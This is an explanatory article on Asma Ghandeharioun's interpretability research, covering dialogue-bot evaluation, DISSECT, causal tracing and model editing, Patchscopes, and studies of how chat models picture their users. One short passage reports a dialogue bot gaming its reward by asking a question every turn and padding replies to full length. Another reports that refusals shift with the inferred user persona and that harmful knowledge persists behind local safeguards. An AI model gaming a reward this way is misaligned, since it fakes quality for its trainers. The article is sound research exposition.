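# Asma Ghandeharioun and Patchscopes for reading language models' hidden representations

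## From dialogue systems to language models, 2014 to 2023

Asma Ghandeharioun is a computer scientist who works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside machine-learning models. Google Research lists her as a senior research scientist with the People + AI Research team at Google DeepMind. She is joint first author of Patchscopes (2024), a method that uses a language model to describe its own internal states in words. People who want to check a language model before relying on it have mostly its output to judge by, and that output can look harmless even when there is something false or dangerous inside the model. Since 2021, her research has largely been about how to examine the inside of a model and how far the results can be trusted.

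Ghandeharioun studied computer engineering at Sharif University of Technology from 2009 to 2014. She then spent seven years at the MIT Media Lab, where Rosalind Picard supervised her doctorate in the Affective Computing group, which studies machines that recognise and respond to human emotion. According to her résumé, she joined Google Research in September 2021, after two internships there, and moved to Google DeepMind in May 2024. In a biography, she describes her subject as systems that "better interpret humans and are better interpreted by humans". She worked on the first of these aims at MIT and has worked almost entirely on the second since.

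### Chatbots and the people who talk to them

In 2019, chatbots for open-ended conversation were poor, and researchers had no good way to measure their quality. In the usual test, a rater read a few lines of existing dialogue and judged one generated reply, so a bot that answered "i'm sorry" to almost everything could do well. Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019) argued in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* that raters need to talk with the bot themselves, and then looked for an automated substitute for the raters.

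They first collected 565 ratings of twelve bots from people who had chatted with a bot for at least three turns. For each conversation they computed automatic measures, including the sentiment of the user's messages, how close the replies were in meaning to the messages, the number of words the user typed and the number of times the user wrote "ha". They used linear regression to find the weights for these measures that best predicted the human ratings. Then they let each bot talk to itself for 100 conversations of ten turns, feeding every reply back in as the next message, and scored these conversations with the fitted formula. To keep the test fair, they fitted the weights for each bot without that bot's conversations.

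The self-play scores correlated with the human ratings at r > .7, while earlier automatic measures stayed below .5. That is a large improvement, but the correlation was calculated from a dozen points, each an average for a whole bot. Ghandeharioun and colleagues cautioned against training a bot directly on the score in this form. They suggested pairing the bot with an outside partner first, or adding a check that its language stays realistic.

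The reason for such caution shows up plainly in the companion paper. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, used signals of this kind as a reward, meaning a number that training tries to push up. The reward combined:

- positive sentiment in the user's messages, and shifts from negative to positive
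- longer conversations and more words typed
- laughter
- similarity in meaning between the user's message and the reply
- questions asked by the bot

The data was a fixed batch of 14,232 exchanges from more than 40 earlier bots, and the new bots could not try anything out on people while they trained. In that setting a model easily overrates replies for which it has almost no data. The remedy was a penalty for straying from the original model, the one that had learned from ordinary text before any reward came in. Training maximised

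$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r]/c - D_{KL}[q \,\|\, p]$$

where *r* is the reward, *c* a constant that sets its weight, *q* the distribution of replies from the bot in training and *p* that of the original model. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, grows as the two distributions drift apart. The general technique was older; Jaques and colleagues were the first to propose it for learning from a fixed batch.

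Without the penalty, the bot gamed the reward by asking a question every turn and filling every reply to the maximum of 30 tokens, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". With the penalty, it wrote recognisable English and tended to be cheerful and polite. Ninety crowdworkers gave 718 ratings. On the sum of five seven-point scales, the best bot with the penalty scored 14.67, compared with 11.91 for the best bot without it. According to a footnote, however, the trained bots drew warmer reactions from users than the original model did, but no higher ratings for quality. The researchers attributed this to the rewards, which did not capture everything that makes a conversation good.

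In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI's models on human comparisons of summaries. They subtracted the same kind of KL penalty from the reward and cited the dialogue paper as the precedent.

### DISSECT: altering an image until the verdict changes

Before she left MIT, Ghandeharioun had begun the other half of her programme with colleagues at Google, using image classifiers. A classifier for skin lesions might output only a probability of melanoma. A heatmap can mark the region that mattered, but it does not show what change in colour or outline would have changed the classification from benign to malignant. *DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced a system that generates images showing such changes.

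The system trains three networks together. A generator receives an image, a target probability and the number of one "knob", and redraws the image so that the classifier being studied outputs the target. A discriminator compares the redrawn images with real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic pictures. The third network, the disentangler, receives the images from before and after the change and predicts which knob was used. Training penalises the generator when that prediction is wrong, which keeps two knobs from making the same change. Further training terms make the generator return the original image when the target equals the classifier's output for that image.

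Raising one setting from 0 to 1 in steps produces a series of images, called a concept traversal, in which a single feature grows stronger and the classification shifts with it. Nobody has to name the concepts beforehand. A person looks at the series and works out what is changing.

They tested DISSECT on three datasets. In 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 computer-drawn scenes, they trained a classifier to accept an image if the object was red or the floor was cyan. DISSECT found both features that led to acceptance, while the closest competing method found the same one twice. They used CelebA, which has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, as a realistic test.

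The hidden bias came from the third dataset, SynthDerm, some 2,600 small pictures of skin lesions that the authors generated. Earlier research had found melanoma classifiers relying on surgical markings on the skin, so the authors added such markings to malignant images more often than to benign ones and trained a classifier on them. Some of DISSECT's traversals made a benign lesion lopsided, jagged or unevenly coloured, which are real signs of melanoma. Another added surgical markings, and the classifier's prediction moved towards melanoma.

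The demonstration is neat, but the researchers had introduced the bias themselves and knew what to look for. They did not study whether people without that knowledge would interpret the traversals correctly, and they state that the method does not guarantee finding every bias.

### Inside a language model

The later work deals with text, so there is no picture to redraw. A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, each a word or a piece of a word. For example, "Space Needle" can be split into "Space", "Need" and "le". The model processes every token through a series of steps called *layers*. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, has 28 layers. After each layer, the model has a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's *hidden representation*, or activation, at that layer. The model uses the last token's vector at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible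 next token.

A model's hidden representations exist only while it processes a particular text, whereas its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same across texts. *Patching* means replacing a hidden representation in one run of the model with one from another run, then letting the first run continue.

Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked which of these parts, at which layers, supply a fact. Their method, *causal tracing*, takes three runs. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", they go like this:

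1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt and the researcher stores every hidden representation. "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher patches in one clean representation, at one token and one layer. The tracing effect is the amount by which "Seattle" recovers.

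Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of where the information is located. Averaged over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the map showed strong effects in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, mostly from the MLPs. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that those MLPs store facts, and built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) on it. ROME is a *model editing* method that changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model places the Space Needle in, say, Paris. In GPT-J, it edits layer 6 by default, based on the averaged tracing results.

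### Does localization inform editing?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested, fact by fact, the seemingly common-sense idea that to edit a fact in a model, one should change the weights where tracing locates it. Peter Hase did the work as a student researcher at Google, with Ghandeharioun as last author. On her page, Ghandeharioun cites the paper as her example of work on controlling models.

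They used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, all from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs true statements with false alternatives. ROME and its successor MEMIT edit within layers 4 to 9, yet for many facts the tracing effect peaked elsewhere, for instance at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

For each fact, they ran ROME at nine layers and computed a rewrite score, which is how far the edit raised the probability of the false answer as a fraction of the largest possible rise. They then compared the score with the tracing effect at the same layer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. The two together explained 94.8%.

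Part of the contrast comes from ROME being so effective. It scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But tracing was still not a useful guide when Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, other measures of success, a second model and a second dataset.

They also changed the editing task, in case the standard one was too unlike causal tracing. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

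| Task | Input | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the standard task) | the prompt | make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing reversal | the prompt | make the answer from the corrupted run more likely |
| Fact erasure | the prompt | make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | the prompt | make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | the prompt with noise on the subject | make "Spain" more likely |

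Fact forcing turns causal tracing into an editing task with the same noise and the same target, and has little practical use. With fine-tuning on this task, the tracing effect explained about 3% of the variance in editing success beyond what the choice of layer explained, compared with about 1.5% in the other experiments. This relation is statistically solid but too small to guide editing. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer works better than choosing a layer from the tracing results.

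Hase and colleagues suggest why an edit can work at a layer that doesn't store the fact. A model builds up information gradually over many layers, and an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had conjectured something similar, that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact equally well. Hase and colleagues acknowledge a problem with their explanation. Swapping a model's layers around badly damages it, so it ought to matter where information enters.

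They still accept causal tracing as a way to show where a model carries a fact during a run, but they treat where best to intervene as a separate question. They limit the claim to short English statements of fact, two models no larger than GPT-J, and methods that work on whole layers.

### Replies and later tests, 2024 to 2026

The finding quickly became widely known in the field, and the survey *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) lists it among the reasons to doubt methods that locate knowledge. Later work has mostly supported it. One weakness of the maps is that they change with the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring such edits, causal tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on which of three sentences led up to the answer. This example covers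 only one fact, but such variation is a problem for anyone who has to choose a single layer to edit.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a more mixed result for models that fill in blanked-out words instead of writing from left to right. In one such model, LLaDA, tracing effects and edit success rose and fell together across the layers (ρ = .98). In another, Dream, the agreement was much weaker (ρ = .33), because edits kept working well past the layers where tracing effects were strongest. The LLaDA result is less of a counterexample to Hase and colleagues than it looks, because it compares whole layers and they compared individual facts.

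Researchers often support a claim about where a model produces a behaviour by editing that location and watching the behaviour change. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found that a successful edit is weak evidence for such a claim. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, using probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property from hidden representations, to pick 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention). The best possible edit at those heads made the model about as truthful as retraining all the heads did, but optimised edits at 16 randomly chosen heads often worked just as well. They also tried editing 24 heads one at a time. Five of these were each enough on their own, and the probes had rated none of the five highly.

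These findings don't settle whether knowing a fact's location is useless for editing it or whether causal tracing finds the wrong location. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue for the second view in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They confirm that edits at the locations tracing methods identify often did no better than retraining the whole model. They suspected that these methods tend to pick out the parts that read a fact out rather than the parts that look it up, since the methods are based only on the final answer.

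To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to name an athlete's sport from the hidden representations, then edited the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy climbed steeply. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, these edits held up better than other edits, both when the question was multiple choice and when the researchers retrained the model on half of the original facts and checked whether the other half came back. Hase and colleagues had scored edits mainly by whether the new answer appeared, and edits to nearly any layer pass that test. The location matters under harsher tests. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) offers similar evidence that edits guided by causal tracing tended to disturb similar but unrelated facts, and that a method that selected individual neurons did so less.

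For the cleanest test so far, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted facts in known locations in a model's weights. In *LACUNA*, they trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on the email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licences of invented people. They split the people into six groups and let data about each group change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights.

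Current methods for removing knowledge suppressed the details in the models' answers, but they were highly imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could bring the details back. A simple method that was given the true location erased the details thoroughly and withstood the same attacks. Knowing where a fact is stored can therefore help a great deal, provided the location is right and the fact is confined to it. LACUNA's training procedure forced that confinement, but ordinary training does not, so in an ordinary model the same fact may be spread over many more weights.

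## Patchscopes, 2024: a language model puts its own hidden states into words

Causal tracing patches hidden representations to find where a model carries a fact. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses patching to find what a representation contains. A language model can already write clear English, so the method patches a hidden representation into a second prompt that leads the model to describe that representation. Avi Caciularu is joint first author with Ghandeharioun, and the other authors are Adam Pearce, Lucas Dixon and Mor Geva. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024.

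### Probes and lenses

Before Patchscopes, the most common way to read a hidden representation was to train a probe. To find out whether the vector for "Spain" encodes the country's currency, a researcher collects vectors for many countries, labels each with the right currency and trains the probe to predict the label from the vector. If the probe predicts well for countries outside its training data, the vectors contain the information in some form. But a probe needs labelled data and can predict only the labels in that data. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that a probe may rely on features that don't affect the model's behaviour.

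The *logit lens*, which dates from 2020, needs no training. In its final output step, a language model rescales the last layer's vector and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to the vector $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer $\ell$, as if the model had stopped there:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

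This works reasonably well for GPT-2, but Belrose and colleagues found it unreliable for several other models. In their example with GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. With BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the input token. One reason is that a model may represent the same feature differently at different layers, while the output step fits only the last. The *tuned lens* therefore translates the vector first:

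$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Belrose and colleagues train the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ separately for each layer, so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The tuned lens was more accurate than the logit lens on every model they tried. Both lenses produce only probabilities for the next token, which reveal little about the first layers, because a model's first layers largely resolve what the input refers to.

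### How a Patchscope works

The project page for *Patchscopes* sets out the method in four steps:

1. The model processes a *source prompt*, "Amazon's former CEO attended Oscars", and the researcher records the hidden representation of "CEO" at a chosen layer.
2. The researcher can transform this vector, for instance to fit a different model. Most of the experiments leave it unchanged.
3. The model begins to process a *target prompt*, "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?", and runs up to a chosen layer.
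4. At that layer, the researcher overwrites the vector of the *placeholder*, "?", with the recorded one. The model continues from there and generates text.

The target prompt repeats each word, so the model should continue the pattern by naming whatever the patched vector represents. Here it writes "Jeff Bezos", a name that appears in neither prompt. In a post on Google's research blog, also titled *Patchscopes*, Caciularu and Ghandeharioun (2024) use the source prompt "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret…". From the vector for "It" at the fourth layer, the model produces "Patchscopes", which means that by that layer it has already connected the pronoun with the right noun.

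The formal definition has a source and a target. The source $(S, i, M, \ell)$ identifies the vector to inspect: prompt $S$, token position $i$, model $M$ and layer $\ell$. The target $(T, i^*, f, M^*, \ell^*)$ specifies how to read it, with prompt $T$, placeholder position $i^*$, transformation $f$, model $M^*$ and layer $\ell^*$. Patching then means the replacement

$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

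where $h$ is the source vector and $\bar{h}$ the vector it overwrites. A *Patchscope* is one particular choice of target.

The logit lens is the special case in which $f$ leaves the vector unchanged and $\ell^*$ is the last layer. Only the output step remains after that, so the target prompt has no influence. The conference slides for *Patchscopes* describe several other earlier methods in the same terms:

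| Method | Target prompt | Target layer | Change to the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | any | last | none |
| Tuned lens | any | last | learned matrix and constant |
| Causal tracing | source prompt with noise | same as source | none |
| Word-repetition Patchscope | repeated words, then "?" | same as source | none |
| Attribute Patchscope | a phrase such as "The official currency of x" | each layer in turn | none |
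| Description Patchscope | three names with descriptions, then "x" | same as source | none |

Probes do not fit the scheme, and the slides list no configuration for them.

### From Wales to Diana

The description Patchscope shows most clearly what the lenses miss. Its target prompt gives three names, each with a short description, such as "Syria: Country in the Middle East", and ends with the placeholder "x". The source prompt is "Diana, Princess of Wales", and the vector comes from its last token, "Wales". Vicuna 13B, a chat model with 40 layers, produced these descriptions:

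| Layer | Description | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | "Country in the United Kingdom" | Wales |
| 3 | "Country in Europe" | Wales |
| 4 | a title held by female sovereigns and queens consort | a princess, unspecified |
| 5 | "Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales" | Princess of Wales, unspecified |
| 6 | "Diana, Princess of Wales (1961-1997), the first wife of Prince Charles" | Diana |

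The model processes the name from right to left, and the whole person appears only at layer 6. Pythia 12B handled "Alexander the Great" similarly. The vector for "Great" first gave Great Britain, then the Wall Street Crash of 1929 (apparently through the Great Depression), and at layer 5 an ancient Greek ruler. A probe could at most have shown the layer at which the right person became identifiable. It would have missed the Great Depression because nobody would have thought to include that as a label.

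To see whether the pattern holds more widely, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects from PopQA, a dataset of questions about entities, and measured the word overlap between the model's descriptions and Wikipedia's. The overlap rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell, and it was much lower for the less popular subjects.

The fall probably has to do with the method rather than the model. Patching overwrites the placeholder only from the target layer onwards, so the layers below still hold vectors for a literal "x", which can influence every token the model generates afterwards. For "Paris Hilton", Vicuna described a hotel company at layer 4 and a socialite at layers 5 and 6, but from layer 7 it described the placeholder itself, and at layer 10 it wrote "x is a placeholder". The researchers call this *placeholder contamination*.

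The model that describes a hidden state can be different from the one that produced it. When Vicuna 13B described vectors from Vicuna 7B, its descriptions were generally closer to Wikipedia's than the smaller model's own, for both popular and obscure subjects. The approach was less effective in the Pythia family, where the 6.9-billion-parameter model described entities better than the 12-billion-parameter one, so size alone doesn't ensure better descriptions. So far, the approach has only worked between models of the same family.

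### Comparisons with the lenses and with probes

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested how early a model's next-word prediction can be decoded from its hidden states. They used four models of 6 to 13 billion parameters (LLaMA 2, Vicuna, GPT-J and Pythia) and 2,000 passages from the Pile, a large text collection. At each layer, they checked how often the word decoded from the last token's vector matched the model's final top prediction. From layer 10 upwards, the word-repetition Patchscope beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens on all four models, by up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. In the first ten layers, all the methods did badly, and the Patchscope was about as accurate as the logit lens and less accurate than the tuned lens.

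The comparison also favours the Patchscope in two ways. When a vector from layer 15 is patched into layer 15, the model still runs all its remaining layers, whereas the lenses skip them. Part of the Patchscope's advantage may therefore come from this extra computation, which the paper mentions in an appendix. The tuned lens was also a simpler version of the one Belrose and colleagues built. The researchers fitted it by linear regression on 10,000 examples to reproduce the final vector, while Belrose and colleagues trained theirs on some 65 million tokens to reproduce the final probabilities.

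The comparison with probes used GPT-J, 12 kinds of fact and 1,453 data points. For the currency of the United States, the source prompt was a passage that mentions the country, the vector came from "States", and the target prompt was "The official currency of x". The competing probe was a logistic regression, trained separately for each layer. These are the seven tasks with a statistically significant difference, with accuracy averaged over all source layers:

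| Task | Probe | Patchscope |
|---|---|---|
| Company's CEO | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| Food's country of origin | 5.1% | 63.8% |
| Tool's purpose | 10.1% | 48.1% |
| Country's currency | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| Fruit's outside colour | 35.5% | 71.0% |
| Substance's phase | 73.8% | 91.9% |
| Object's superclass | 65.6% | 54.8% |

The Patchscope did significantly better on six of these tasks and significantly worse on one, with no significant difference on the other five. Caciularu and Ghandeharioun write in the blog post that it "significantly outperforms other techniques", which is true for half of the tasks.

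The scoring favored the Patchscope. For each source vector, the researchers tried every target layer and counted a success if the right answer appeared in the next 20 tokens for any of them. This gave the Patchscope 28 attempts on GPT-J, which has 28 layers, while the probe got one. The probes also had little training data, since six of the tasks had fewer than 40 data points. A probe can only name chief executives who occur in its training data, a severe handicap when almost every company has a different one. The results support the claim that a Patchscope can recover many facts without labelled data or a fixed list of answers, but they are weaker evidence that it reads a vector more accurately than a well-trained probe would.

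The ranking also depends on the layer. Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on eight tasks in *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, an interactive article that Google calls an Explorable. The Patchscope did better in early layers on seven of the tasks, and the probe did better in some later layers on four. According to slides by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, probes can do better in later layers when there are few possible answers and a linear classifier can separate them easily. Their explanation is that later vectors increasingly represent the next word instead of the subject, which makes the subject's attributes harder for the model to extract.

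### Two-step questions

Patching can also change a model's answer. Language models can sometimes recall two facts separately but fail to combine them. Given "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", Vicuna 13B generated a multiple-choice question about people named Joe, John, Mike and Jim, and answered Jim. The researchers then took the vector from the end of the prompt, where the model has processed the description of the company, and patched it into an earlier token of the same prompt. This lets the model identify the company before the CEO. After the patch, it continued the prompt with Satya Nadella.

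This raised accuracy on the test set from 19.57% (9 of 46 questions) to 50% (23 of 46). Prompting the model to reason step by step gave 35.71%. However, the test set was very small. Ghandeharioun and colleagues generated 1,104 questions and kept the 46 for which the model knew both facts separately, and 33 of those begin with a food's country of origin.

The 35.71% for step-by-step reasoning seems to come from a smaller set of questions, because no whole number of answers out of 46 gives that percentage. With 46 questions or fewer, it can only be 5 of 14, 10 of 28 or 15 of 42. The comparison with the other two figures is therefore uncertain.

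A question counted as solved if any pair of source and target layers produced the correct answer within 20 tokens. A 40-layer model has up to 1,600 such pairs, so patching again had many chances to succeed. The researchers also had to know where each step of the question began and ended. Caciularu and Ghandeharioun present the result as an illustration and caution against treating it as a general correction method.

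In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), a larger follow-up, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, including Mor Geva, removed the need to know the question's structure. They built a dataset of 82,020 two-step questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and tested six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they excluded questions it could answer by a shortcut, for instance if it also gave Yoko Ono for "The spouse of Imagine is". From the rest, they sampled 202 to 595 questions per model that the model got wrong even though it could supply both facts.

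They first used a description Patchscope to look for the intermediate answer, John Lennon, at the last token of "Imagine". It usually appeared in the early layers, and the final answer appeared in later layers, at the end of the prompt. They explain the errors by suggesting that the intermediate answer sometimes arrives too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the second fact. The timing only partly supports this, since on average the intermediate answer appeared later in the failures than in the successes for four of the six models, but earlier for the other two.

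Biran and colleagues then tested the explanation directly with *back-patching*, which takes a token's vector from a later layer and inserts it at an earlier layer for the same token, so that the model repeats some of its processing. For 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token, at least one pair of layers led to the right answer. This is better evidence than the original 46 questions that the models often contain the needed information but don't use it early enough. But it still relies on choosing the best pair of layers after seeing the results. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not yet a practical method, and that step-by-step prompting would be far more effective for getting correct answers.

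### Interpreting the output

A Patchscope can produce the right answer even if the vector didn't explicitly contain it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues state that success shows only that the vector holds enough information for the model to arrive at the attribute without the original context. If the vector for "States" yields "dollar", it may only identify the United States, and the model may look up the currency during the second run. The same could be true of "Jeff Bezos". A Patchscope thus shows what the model can decode from a representation, but it can't establish that the dollar or Bezos was part of the model's computation when it processed the source prompt.

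Biran and colleagues see an advantage in this. They argue that if the model can extract a piece of information during the inspection, there is reason to think it can also do so while answering the original question. However, in their own results, the Patchscope also recovered the intermediate answer for 41% to 78% of the questions that the models got wrong, so having the information available was not always enough to reach the right final answer.

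The descriptions can also be false, as Hussein and colleagues note, and they depend on how the researcher sets up the Patchscope. For the word-repetition prompt, the choice of example words made little difference, particularly in the upper layers. For layers and positions, the Explorable offers a few rules of thumb:

- When the same model does both runs, start with the same layer for source and target.
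- For longer, open-ended descriptions, try a target layer earlier than the source layer.
- Avoid late target layers, where the model has mostly moved on from interpreting the input to producing the output.
- Put the placeholder late in the target prompt, which reduces contamination.

The Patchscopes paper gives no general guidelines for designing target prompts. It suggests that for complicated questions, researchers may need to know how information moves through the model, or to try many configurations to find the best one. Comparing configurations is feasible when the right answer is known, as it was in all of the paper's experiments. A researcher studying something unknown about a model has no answer to check against, and different layers may give different descriptions of the same vector.

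## What inspection can do for safety: results and stated views, 2024 to 2025

Someone inspecting a model for safety may want to know why it refuses one person's request and answers another's. Nobody has a list of possible reasons to train a probe on, or a right answer to check the model's description against. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) applied Patchscopes to a question of this kind in *Who's asking?*, which studied the *user persona*, the attributes a model infers about the person it is talking to.

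### How a model pictures its user

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with theft or spreading misinformation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues examined the effects of this training inside a model and found that whether it refused depended significantly on what kind of user it inferred it was talking to.

To look for a reason, they altered the model's internal representation of the user to make the user seem more altruistic or more selfish, then used a Patchscope to have the model put the resulting hidden representations into words. One test used no request, only the start of a sentence about what some unspecified people would probably do. The model wrote that they would "ask for your permission before making any changes" or keep personal information confidential when the user was made to seem altruistic, and that they would "try to sell you something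 or ask for your personal information" when the user was made to seem selfish. Nothing in the source prompt concerned privacy or sales, so the model must have supplied these expectations from its own associations with the two traits.

The researchers then had the model describe the motives behind requests that it ought to refuse. The same request could come out as innocent or as sinister, depending on the picture of the user. Free descriptions are hard to compare, so they also had the model complete a sentence about the user's motives and computed

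$$m = \frac{p_{\text{good}} - p_{\text{bad}}}{p_{\text{good}} + p_{\text{bad}}}$$

from the probabilities of "good" and "bad" as the next word. The score runs from −1, when only "bad" has any probability, to 1, when only "good" does. Measured against the unaltered model, it was higher for the unselfish user than for the selfish one.

Some difference was expected, since the researchers had added the trait to the representations before reading them out. The trait also changed how the model described the request itself, which is more informative. Whether this changed interpretation causes the change in refusals is less clear. To show that, the researchers would have to change how the model interprets the request without changing how it represents the user. They claim only that the ascribed motives "may help explain" the effect.

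Their other main finding is that when the model refused, the hidden representations at earlier layers often still contained harmful content, so a safe answer doesn't show that such content is absent. The safeguards against different requests also seemed to sit in different layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that safety training adds local safeguards rather than reducing the harmful capability throughout the model.

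This is a good argument for looking inside a model, but it doesn't mean that every refusal is a sham. A developer may be content with a model that knows how thefts work and reliably declines to help with one. But the safeguard can fail, and the model would still have the knowledge.

The evidence comes mostly from one model, Meta's Llama 2 13B chat, released in 2023, with preliminary checks on Google's Gemma 7B. The refusal results also depend on human raters, who agreed only modestly on whether replies were harmful or safe. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.415, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from guessing. This figure excludes replies that the raters found uninformative.

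A second language model scored the replies for the main results. When the researchers added its labels to the human ones, alpha fell slightly, to 0.378. They conclude from this that the model is a reasonable substitute for human raters. It seems to disagree with people only a little more than they disagree with each other, but even the human raters evidently had trouble telling harmful replies from safe ones.

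### A simplified picture can fail on new data

Before releasing a model, developers want to predict how it will behave in untested situations. Researchers often study a simplified version of the model's hidden representations, because the full vectors have too many dimensions to picture. They keep the few directions along which the vectors vary most, or sort the vectors into clusters, and interpret the result. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether such a simplification still matches the model on unfamiliar data in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). Dan Friedman did the work as a student researcher at Google, and Ghandeharioun was the last author.

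Their main experiment used sequences of brackets such as "([]){}", in which every closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. They trained small two-layer models on 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict closing brackets that came at least ten positions after the matching opening brackets. The task suits the purpose because people can write down an exact algorithm for it, and the trained models had learned a similar one. The first layer computed how deeply nested each position was, and the second used that depth to find the bracket that needed closing.

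The second layer finds the bracket through attention. Each token has a query vector, which the model compares with the key vectors of the tokens before it, and the best matches receive the most attention. With the queries as the rows of a matrix $Q$ and the keys as the rows of $K$, the simplification amounts to this change:

$$\text{softmax}(QK^\top) \;\rightarrow\; \text{softmax}(Q\,V_kV_k^\top K^\top)$$

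Here $V_k$ holds the $k$ most important directions, which Friedman and colleagues computed from 1,000 training sequences. They ran the model with the right-hand version and compared its predictions with the original's.

The simplified model, which used only four directions, matched nearly 100% of the original model's predictions on sequences whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, with only the types of bracket changed. On new arrangements, the original still closed almost every bracket correctly, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from the original's. A researcher who had tested the simplified model only on familiar arrangements would have underestimated what the original could do.

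The leading directions seem to capture coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. These features are enough for the easier cases, but the harder ones depend on finer differences that the simplification removes. Choosing the directions from more varied data might help in some cases, but a feature that matters in new situations can still account for little of the variation.

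Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, making the model look more capable than it was. It made the second layer attend only to the best match, and it reproduced the original model well until the brackets were nested more deeply than in training. On those deeper brackets, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better.

Friedman and colleagues compare the problem to research on the retina. Early experiments used simple bars and grids, so they could not have revealed that some neurons respond only to an object moving differently from its background.

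The researchers studied tiny models and simplified one component at a time. When they simplified somewhat larger models trained to complete Java code, the simplified versions were again less faithful to the originals on other programming languages, but not on more deeply nested Java.

A Patchscope passes on the whole vector, so it avoids this error. It still needs testing on unfamiliar cases. In the original experiments, its descriptions were much worse for obscure subjects than for popular ones, and a safety investigation is likely to be about something obscure.

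### Explanations tested by intervention

Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to change the model's output. If a researcher has correctly found where a model represents coffee, strengthening that representation should make the model write about coffee. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas, Ghandeharioun and a fourth author (2024) go further and treat intervention as "a fundamental goal of interpretability". They cite *Does Localization Inform Editing?* as an example of the illusions that arise when nobody tests the link between an explanation and its use.

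They put several methods into one scheme. A method translates a hidden vector $x$ into features $z$ that a person can read, the researcher edits one feature, and a reverse step turns the result back into a vector from which the model continues:

$$z = f(x), \qquad z' = \text{Edit}(z), \qquad \hat{x}' = g(z')$$

The logit lens and the tuned lens use the words in the vocabulary as features, and a probe has a single feature, the property it predicts. The fourth method, the *sparse autoencoder*, is a separately trained network that splits a vector into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. People or language models must then label these features. Only the sparse autoencoder came with a reverse step, so Bhalla and colleagues built one for the lenses and described how to build one for probes.

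They introduced two measures:

- The *intervention success rate* is how often strengthening a feature makes it appear in the model's output.
- The *coherence-intervention tradeoff* is how far the text loses grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt as the success rate goes up.

A language model scored coherence, and its scores correlated well with those of human raters (r = 0.71 to 0.94, depending on the model).

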